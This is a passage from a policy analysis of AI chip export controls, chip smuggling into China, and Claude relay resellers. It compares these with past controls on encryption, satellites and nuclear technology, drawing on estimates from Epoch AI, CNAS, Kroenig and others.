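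In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) expects such measures to have little effect because the trade is too profitable. He notes that the US government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. He thinks the June controls on Fable and Mythos probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only by keeping the models from nearly everyone.

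China's government could do more damage to the relays than Washington could, because the relays advertise on Chinese shopping sites and take payment through Chinese payment apps. Its September investigation suggests that it worries more about Chinese data leaving the country than about American AI coming in. It may act against companies that send police records to Claude but leave ordinary resellers alone.

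American AI companies can try to reduce the relays' discount without government help by limiting free credits, making subscriptions harder to split among customers and catching stolen cards sooner. A relay that had to pay the list price would need to charge at least 7 yuan per dollar of use instead of 1 yuan. Customers who came for the discount would leave, and only those who use relays because of the block would remain.

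## Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. It has restricted chips for much longer than it has restricted any model. Researchers have estimated how many chips smugglers moved, how many chips Chinese companies bought legally, and how far Chinese manufacturers have caught up.

### How the rules changed

The October 2022 rules stopped Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China without a license. Nvidia designed weaker versions that fell just outside the rules, and a year later the Commerce Department extended the rules to cover them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the department also tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then made the H20, which has about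 15% of the H100's computing speed. The department required a license for that chip in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July.

The next change made sales easier. Since January 15, 2026, the department has reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and proof that American customers have enough supply. The US government takes a 25% share of H200 sales, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips are still banned.

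Earlier controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in other countries. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in a technical unit, works out to roughly 760 H100s. The department also required licenses for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, and gives data centers that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a license.

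Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes how a scandal hastened the November rule, after leaks about Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The timing had little to do with what Chinese AI companies did that month, so changes in their plans just afterward are more likely to be effects of the rule.

### How many chips smugglers moved

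Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after the second round of controls in October 2023. That month, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of restricted chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024. Until the second round, Chinese companies could legally buy chips nearly as good as the banned ones, so the timing suggests that smuggled chips replaced legal purchases. However, demand for AI chips was also rising everywhere after the release of ChatGPT, so the controls may not be the only cause.

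Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The first adds up chips that court cases and news reports say left legitimate supply chains, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s). It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of the total. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The methods give middle estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

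Epoch AI compares its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk.

| Year | Source | Restricted chips smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| 2025 | Zakaria | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but their total computing power tripled because smugglers switched to Blackwell chips.

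China does not forbid the sale of these chips, so sellers can advertise. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings imply a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the sellers' figures are unreliable.

Trade statistics suggest that smuggling increased in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan records shipping to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes first. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which fits AI servers but not ordinary ones. The paper values this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026 and estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts of power, enough to run about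 a million H100s, have ended up in China. But customs data cannot separate smuggled servers from any that had a license.

### The main cases

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips. In the larger one, the Justice Department accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

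The other large case involves Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations on the Entity List. The remaining cases are much smaller. In one, a plea deal concerning a company called Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

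Allen describes how smugglers fooled inspectors by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attaching them to other machines. This kind of fraud is one reason the undetected total is so uncertain.

### What buyers paid, and what they would have bought

Smuggled chips usually sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. One smuggler sold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million. Relays can undercut Anthropic's price for Claude by splitting subscriptions, but a smuggler has to pay for every chip. The markup, like other high prices for restricted goods, is not evidence of an allure effect. The option of renting chips abroad probably kept the price from rising further, because few companies would pay a smuggler five times the normal price for chips they could legally use in Malaysia. If so, the markup should grow now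 that the United States has restricted renting.

The ban on the H20 in the spring of 2025 is the best available test of displacement because it removed a legal product for only about three months. The *Financial Times* found that Chinese distributors sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in that period. *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* adds that several distributors began selling B200s, a Blackwell model, in May, the month after the ban began. However, the B200 was new, so smugglers would probably have sold it that spring anyway. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the ban ended.

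Many companies preferred to buy chips legally even when it was a much worse deal. Between the H20's launch in 2024 and the ban, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. They had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, so they cost about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The smuggled chips sold during the ban cost about $23,000 per H100-equivalent, based on Epoch AI's estimate of which models they were. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the H20 has fast memory and runs finished models better than its computing speed suggests. But large companies evidently paid a great deal to avoid smuggled chips, which come with legal risk and no support from Nvidia.

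Whether the controls reduced China's supply depends on how many chips its companies would otherwise have bought. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate were about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so the world total was roughly 22 million. China had about 2 million from all sources, or 9%. In November 2023, Nvidia told investors that China and the other countries under the controls had recently provided 20% to 25% of its data-center revenue. If China had held 20% of the world's AI computing power, it would have had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its actual total. The smuggled chips equal about 15% of that amount.

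The 20% benchmark may be too high, since American companies' spending on chips rose so fast after 2023 that China's share of the world's chips might have fallen even without the controls. But it would have had to fall to about 3%, or 7% at the top of Epoch AI's range, for smuggling alone to make up for the purchases China lost. The controls therefore very probably left China with fewer advanced chips than unrestricted sales would have.

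### Renting chips abroad

These totals leave out the chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries. According to *Jensen Huang’s affair will shut back-door trade of AI chips to China* (Sier, 2026), Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance used data centers in Southeast Asia. A White House adviser said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Renting was generally legal, and it let companies use Blackwell chips without paying a smuggler's markup.

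Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) traces this possible loophole to May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce an earlier rule on worldwide chip exports. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a license. A spokesperson said the requirement dated from 2023.

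AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that when the Nvidia scandal broke, Chinese AI companies hurried to rent more chips before the government could stop them. The prospect of a restriction thus temporarily raised demand. The most likely reason is that companies moved up rentals they would have wanted later, since the chips themselves had not become more attractive. An AI company could cause a similar rush by announcing in advance that it will withdraw a model, and if customers can download the weights, those who do so in time will keep them permanently.

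Demand weakened soon after the rule was announced. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and Asian data centers began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. The fall in price could have other causes, including that month's slump in technology shares. But if Chinese customers had simply moved to other data centers outside China, Asian operators would have had less reason to look for new customers.

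The clearest forecasts of the rule's effects come from people at or close to the Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business until 2028.

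The rule had been in force for only a week when these reports appeared, so they describe expectations rather than results. The sources at Moonshot and Z.ai are anonymous, and a company behind schedule might welcome an outside explanation. One source also blamed part of GLM-5.5's delay on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, which are unrelated to chips. Moonshot's forecast assumes that it loses all overseas access, but the rule allows licenses and small rentals. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can also legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

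### Chinese-made chips

Huawei makes China's leading alternative to Nvidia's chips. People in the industry generally compare its Ascend 910C to the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Even if each of these had matched an H100, they would have added less than half the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China that year.

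Other companies are designing chips too. In September 2026, Alibaba's chief executive called its Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). But two months later the company warned that the new rule could affect its plans for data centers abroad, so it evidently still relies on American chips there.

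Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that American controls on chipmaking equipment make it costly for China to produce enough chips. Chinese manufacturers also lack a domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can use Chinese ones at extra cost.

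China's government has held back purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them. It restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its ban in July 2025, and in 2026 it was reportedly hesitant to let companies buy the H200. This protected Huawei from American competition when American rules no longer did, but it hurt China's AI companies.

### Whether the controls helped Chinese rivals

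Huang argues that the controls encourage China to develop chips that could compete with Nvidia's, China Money Network reports. Nvidia would benefit from selling more chips in China, but independent experts make a similar point. Those quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) think the latest rule reduces access in the short term and gives Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development.

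China began supporting its chip industry long before October 2022. The national chip fund dates from 2014, and a 2015 industrial plan set targets for making more chips at home. Huawei introduced its first Ascend chips in 2018. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. If the third round had grown at the same rate as the second, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the fund raised about 44 billion, or 15%, more than the trend after 2022.

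That comparison is rough, because two earlier rounds are a weak basis for a trend and the fund is only part of the state's support. The 2019 round also came after the United States began restricting Huawei that May, so some of the earlier growth may have been a response to controls. Still, the figures suggest that the controls strengthened an existing policy more than they created a new one.

The controls probably helped Chinese chipmakers mainly by giving them customers. A Chinese cloud company that could buy an Nvidia H100 had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software. Once it could no longer buy one, its engineers had to make Huawei's Ascend chips work, and Huawei could learn from their complaints. That demand would have been hard to create with subsidies alone, and Beijing could preserve it later by discouraging purchases from Nvidia.

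But the controls affect chipmakers and AI companies differently. Huawei gains a protected market, while Moonshot has to use worse chips or fewer of them. Whether the controls speed up the spread of frontier models depends mainly on how they affect AI companies, at least until Chinese chips are good and plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's. The AI companies' rush to rent overseas chips in November suggests they expected to lose more from the controls than they would gain.

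The table shows Rhodium Group's estimates of American computing power in 2030, as a multiple of what Chinese companies would have, under two policies. Under the first, Chinese companies may rent chips through American cloud providers. Under the second, the United States strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and remote use and stops H200 sales to China.

| American policy | China expands chip production successfully | China's expansion is weak |
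|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict controls | 5 times | 17 times |

If the policy made no difference to China's chip production, strict controls would leave the larger gap in either column. Suppose instead that China succeeded only because of the controls, and that its expansion would otherwise have been weak. The American lead in 2030 would then be five times under either policy. Rhodium Group puts the lead in 2027 at 12 times under strict controls and seven times under the looser policy, so the controls would still have slowed Chinese companies in the meantime. After 2030, however, a China with a strong chip industry could keep closing the gap, and the critics could turn out to be right. These scenarios show how much the controls would have to boost Chinese chipmaking to cancel their advantage by 2030, but they don't estimate the actual effect.

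Critics also argue that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to get more out of each chip. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times as large because of a new design. Scarcity may well have encouraged such work, but companies with plenty of chips also want to cut costs. Rhodium Group estimates that strict controls would double the American lead in 2027, from six to 12 times. To offset that, Chinese companies would have to get about twice as much from each chip as they otherwise would. American companies can also copy any efficient methods that Chinese companies publish.

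Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones while the controls were in force, as AISI's tests of hacking ability showed. But an analyst at the research firm Omdia told AFP that Chinese companies were still training their models on the latest Nvidia chips. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence about Chinese chips, and leaky controls may have allowed much of the narrowing.

The shortage gave Chinese companies more reason to copy American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found that American models' outputs were being used in increasingly sophisticated ways to train Chinese models, partly to offset the chip controls (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). A company short of chips can save computing power by training its model on Claude's answers instead of developing every capability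 from scratch, though it still needs chips for that training. Chip controls thus increase proliferation pressure on models even where they reduce the supply of chips.

### Why chips are easier to restrict than weights

A Blackwell chip is much harder to copy than GPT-2, which two students could copy in a summer. Nvidia relies on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for its most advanced chips, and building a rival factory takes years and specialized machines that few companies make. A smuggled chip also serves only one buyer at a time. To supply ten times as many buyers, smugglers have to move ten times as many chips, which gives customs officers and Nvidia's inspectors more chances to catch them.

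A single theft of a model's weights can be enough for the thieves to give the model to everyone. If a company's defenses have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed. By contrast, if officials stop 90% of smuggled chips, buyers get only 10% of the computing power they ordered. The partial success of chip controls is therefore poor evidence that a company could contain a leak.

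Hosted access is more like chips. Each resold Claude account can serve a limited number of customers, and Anthropic can shut it down, so a regional block can keep reducing use even if some people always get around it. Chip controls also make leaked weights less useful to anyone who lacks the chips to run them.

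## Earlier export controls: encryption, satellites and nuclear technology

The United States restricted exports of other technologies long before it restricted AI chips. Encryption software is the closest precedent for a model's weights, because anyone with a copy of either can make another for almost nothing. Satellites and nuclear equipment are physical goods that few countries could make when the controls began.

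### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Before 1996, the American government treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Late that year, the Clinton administration moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan to develop products with recovery features, which let someone other than the user unlock the data.

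Even 56-bit keys soon offered little protection. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, it would have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds.

Much stronger encryption was already available for free. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and other people soon spread it abroad over the internet. Federal investigators investigated for about three years whether he had exported munitions without a license, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Supporters also published PGP's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

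Zimmermann said he released PGP when he did because of a Senate bill urging companies to let the government read encrypted messages. The threat of a restriction hurried the release of a program he was already writing, much as the prospect of new chip controls later made Chinese companies hurry to rent chips. The investigation made PGP famous, but nobody has reliable counts of its users before and after, so it is unclear whether the publicity made more people want it.

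In 1995, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, also challenged the controls in court. The State Department had told him that he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed with Bernstein that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then decided to rehear the case with more judges, so the panel's ruling never became binding precedent.

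The government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes regulations of January 14, 2000, which simplified exports of strong encryption. Companies still had to submit products for review before selling them and report on exports afterward. The government could also review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern, as before.

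### Whether the controls created foreign rivals

American software companies had argued for years that the rules were driving customers to foreign competitors. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey from George Washington University, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had found in December 1997. On average, the foreign products were about as good as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey.

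The number of products does not measure how many people used them, and some of the increase may come from better searching. Mexico's total rose from one to six because the researchers discovered five products from a company founded in 1996. They also did not update the earlier count of 963 American products, so there is no way to tell whether foreign production was growing faster than American production.

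Hoffman and colleagues confirmed that 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used encryption stronger than the 56-bit standard. The true number may have been higher, and some of the weaker products may date from when the American export limit was 40 bits. But if the controls had been the main reason for making these products, most should have offered something American companies could not export. Many foreign companies were probably selling encryption simply because more businesses were going online.

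The controls helped some foreign rivals. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption to browsers that American rules limited to 40 bits. An American government advisory panel reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue, so the rules had cost American companies sales of other software too. Some American companies responded by buying or financing encryption firms abroad and leaving the engineers there, so that those firms could sell worldwide under looser rules.

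Foreign sellers used the controls in their advertising. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, promised long keys and "no backdoors". Data Fellows, a Finnish company, told customers that its products gave "much more security" than American ones covered by the export rules. The controls made American products less attractive, because customers could buy only deliberately weakened versions and concluded that American products were worse.

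Much of the knowledge needed for encryption was already outside the United States. When the US government asked for proposals for a new encryption standard, 10 of the 15 candidates came from other countries, and in 2000 it chose a Belgian design. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the expertise was already available in many places, so the technology was not "slipping away from the United States".

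### Who the encryption controls stopped

The controls may still have delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, which was useful to intelligence agencies. In 1996, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency reported that American software still dominated world markets, and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from adding better security to general-purpose software. Netscape, for example, offered a 128-bit browser in the United States and a 40-bit version elsewhere, and many Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to download.

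The share of would-be users stopped (*b* in the break-even condition) was therefore probably high among people who used whatever encryption came with their software, but it was close to zero among people who cared enough to look for PGP. Such a control can still help a spy agency, because many of the people the agency watches never look for anything better. But most of the ordinary customers the control leaves with weak encryption are people the government has no reason to spy on.

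Nobody has measured how long the delay lasted. In 1996, a National Research Council committee, whose report Hoffman and colleagues summarize, concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them.

Many websites still accepted weak "export-grade" keys 15 years after the export controls ended. They had originally accepted these keys, alongside strong ones, so that they could communicate with exported browsers. In 2015, researchers disclosed two attacks that exploited this, FREAK and Logjam. An attacker who could intercept a connection altered its opening messages so that the website used an export-grade key, then broke the key and read or changed the traffic. In the FREAK attack, breaking a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. Researchers found that about 8% of the most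 popular websites that used encryption were vulnerable to Logjam. The government had required weak keys in exported software so that it could spy on foreigners, but the attacks they made possible also threatened Americans.

### Satellites without American parts

In the 1990s, American companies sometimes launched commercial satellites on Chinese rockets. After two launches failed, engineers from the satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped investigate. A congressional committee concluded that the engineers' advice could make Chinese missiles more reliable. Congress put all commercial satellites and their parts on the munitions list, starting in March 1999. Exporters then needed a State Department license even to sell a communications satellite to an ally.

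American companies made about 83% of the world's commercial satellites before 1999 and about 50% by 2008, according to one widely quoted count. Other counts differ, partly because some measure revenue and others orders. The market is also so small that chance affects the shares. In a year with 20 large orders, each order accounts for five percentage points.

The new rules were only one of several causes. Telecommunications companies cut their spending after the crash of 2000, European satellite makers merged into larger firms with strong government support, and a strong dollar made American satellites expensive for part of the period. American customers needed no export license to buy from a domestic company, so comparing them with foreign customers could help separate the effect of the rules from the other causes.

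The satellites that European companies chose to build are better evidence of substitution. Thales Alenia Space and its predecessor sold satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Chinese operators bought several and launched them on Chinese rockets. The companies probably avoided American parts, and advertised their absence, because American rules made those parts a problem.

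However, the American parts proved harder to replace than advertised. In 2013, the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty for exporting electronics without the required licenses, and some of those electronics had gone into the supposedly ITAR-free satellites. Thales Alenia dropped the product line. European companies could design and assemble a complete satellite, but they still depended on some specialized American electronics.

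In a law signed in January 2013, Congress allowed the president to relax satellite export controls, and most commercial satellites moved to the Commerce Department's lighter rules in November 2014. The United States still barred sales to China and launches on Chinese rockets. The reform removed much of the burden on trade with allies but kept the restrictions on China, which were the original purpose of the controls.

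### Whether nuclear help leads to nuclear weapons

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is producing the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A country can enrich uranium in fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, or it can separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is called reprocessing. If controls on this technology work, countries that get foreign help should acquire weapons more often than similar countries that do not.

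Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tested this with data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted help as sensitive if it involved designing or building a nuclear weapon, supplying enough weapons-grade material for one, or building enrichment or reprocessing plants. By his count, twelve countries had received such help, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, compared with only six of all the other countries.

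He used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which compares the rates at which countries without weapons acquire them. In simplified form, a country's rate in year *t* is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(β*x* + γ*z*).

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline rate, *x* is 1 if the country has received sensitive help and 0 if not, and *z* stands for other influences, such as wealth, industry, military rivals and allies with nuclear weapons. Kroenig used the data to estimate β and γ, and got 2.093 for β. Since e^2.093 is about 8.1, a country that had received help acquired weapons at about eight times the rate of a similar country that had not.

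Countries that want weapons also look for help, which could produce such a result even if the help were useless. In an invented example, 10 countries are determined to get a weapon and 100 are not. With or without help, each determined country has a 30% chance of succeeding and each of the others has a 1% chance. If six countries from each group received help, about 16% of recipients would acquire weapons, compared with 2% of the rest, a sevenfold difference caused entirely by motive.

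Suppliers' choices add to the problem. Kroenig also found that countries tend to give sensitive nuclear help to those that share an enemy with them. A country with a dangerous enemy has more reason than most to want a nuclear weapon.

Kroenig made two further comparisons that reduce this problem. The first included only the 18 countries that had weapons programs, all of which presumably wanted a weapon to some degree. The second used matching, which pairs each observation of a country that had received help with a similar observation of one that had not. The table shows his results, with ranges calculated from his published standard errors.

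| Countries compared | Number of countries | Rate with help, as a multiple of the rate without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, adjusted for other influences | 156 | 8.1 | 2.3–28 |
| Only those with weapons programs | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1–17 |
| Matched countries | 48 | 12.8 | 1.7–96 |

The estimate for countries with weapons programs is probably the most useful, because it excludes countries that never tried to build a weapon. It is about half the size of the first estimate, which is consistent with motive explaining part of the difference, but the ranges overlap. Matching can account only for what researchers can measure, and they have no good measure of how much a government wants a weapon.

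All of these results also depend on very few cases. Only China, Israel and Pakistan received help and then acquired weapons, so dropping any two of them makes the effect of help statistically insignificant.

The history of those three countries makes the effect more credible. France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant and gave it a weapon design. Within about seven years, Israel went from a small research reactor to assembling its first weapon. China gave Pakistan enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design in the 1980s. Israel and Pakistan might have succeeded without help, but help on this scale very likely saved them years.

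Kroenig also mentions that the Soviet Union and China refused to help Egypt, which never acquired a nuclear weapon. But his list shows that France helped Egypt with reprocessing in 1980, so a lack of foreign suppliers doesn't fully explain Egypt's restraint.

### Peaceful nuclear help

Researchers disagree more sharply about help with civilian nuclear energy. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries receiving this help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor increased the risk, so he concluded that no nuclear help is "proliferation-proof".

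Kroenig, by contrast, found that countries that had received help building a reactor were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, though this result was statistically significant in only some of his models. He suggests that some countries may have given up the chance to develop weapons in return for help with nuclear energy, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 intended. Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements, while Kroenig recorded whether a country had ever received help building a reactor.

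*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) also disagrees with Fuhrmann. It argues that an energy program makes it easier for other countries to notice a secret weapons program and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. If so, sharing some technology can reduce proliferation by giving the supplier information and influence. Hosted access gives an AI provider a similar advantage.

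### Centrifuges built without help

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controls on technology can no longer be the main way to prevent nuclear proliferation. He writes that nearly all countries could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or any materials that export rules could cover. His evidence is the history of centrifuge programs in about 20 countries and declassified American and British studies. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 countries built enrichment plants without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives a similar figure, reporting that 14 countries developed centrifuges with few technical and human resources.

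The technical barrier to building centrifuges seems to have fallen over time. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an American estimate from around 1960 that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country to build a centrifuge plant. Kemp found that technology stopped being a serious obstacle during the 1970s and 1980s, as manufacturing tools improved and the centrifuge design stayed the same. Kroenig's results are consistent with this, since in his main model countries above a modest threshold of industrial development acquired nuclear weapons at about 31 times the rate of those below it, a much larger effect than foreign help had.

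Most countries that could build centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build nuclear weapons. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp suggests that many governments are satisfied with being able to build a weapon if they need one and do not want to damage relations with other countries by building one. He therefore recommends reducing the security threats that make governments want weapons and strengthening the stigma against having them.

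But Kemp would keep the controls. They make it harder to build advanced centrifuges and can force a country to spend time solving problems that a supplier could have solved. They were also more effective in Libya, and possibly Iraq, where the government struggled to run a research program. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, warns that journalists, diplomats and scholars have exaggerated how many countries could build a weapon quickly. A country that can make one centrifuge work still has to build and run many more, then turn the enriched uranium into a weapon.

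Foreign help can even slow a program down. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, describes how the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco. The plans were incomplete, were for a complicated design that Urenco had already abandoned, and lacked the practical knowledge that engineers gain from experience. Pakistan took six years to complete its version, while countries that designed their own simpler centrifuges took an average of two. Khan's network later sold the same technology to Libya and Iran, whose programs inherited many of the problems.

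Pakistan had less industry than many countries in the comparison, so the six-year figure does not prove that it would have finished in two years without the plans. But Montgomery identifies another disadvantage of buying through the network. Its customers used the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and in 2003 they followed a shipment from the factory to Libya. Kroenig is probably right that good help speeds up a weapons program, and Montgomery is probably right that bad help can delay one.

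The number of suppliers may matter as much as what each is willing to sell. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Gheorghe argues that competing suppliers offer easier terms to avoid losing the sale. Restrictions work better when the great powers can stop this competition, as the United States and the Soviet Union increasingly did after India's nuclear test in 1974. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990 and one from 1991 to 2014.

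The slowdown fits her argument, but it is weak evidence on its own. If the ten countries had been equally likely to acquire weapons at any time in those 70 years, the chance of seven or more doing so in the first 30 would be about 8%. The slowdown could also have other causes, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and several of the countries with the strongest motives already had weapons by then.

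### Copying, makers and existing demand

PGP escaped control because one person could write it and anyone could copy it. Satellite operators and governments seeking nuclear weapons need physical equipment, and Khan's customers found that copied plans did not give them the skill to build what the plans described. Leaked weights are closer to PGP, since the people who downloaded LLaMA could run it without knowing how Meta had trained it. But building a substitute for a frontier model takes far more money and computing power than writing an encryption program, so controls on chips can slow a rival developer, though no similar control could have slowed Zimmermann's work on PGP.

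The United States could not restrict encryption or satellites alone for long because buyers could turn to foreign suppliers. Hoffman and colleagues found 512 companies making or distributing encryption products abroad. Far fewer companies made satellites, but a customer needed only one European company willing to sell. Nuclear suppliers were also few, and the most powerful countries shared an interest in limiting nuclear sales. American AI companies have no agreement to limit access to models with Chinese developers, who publish the weights of competing models.

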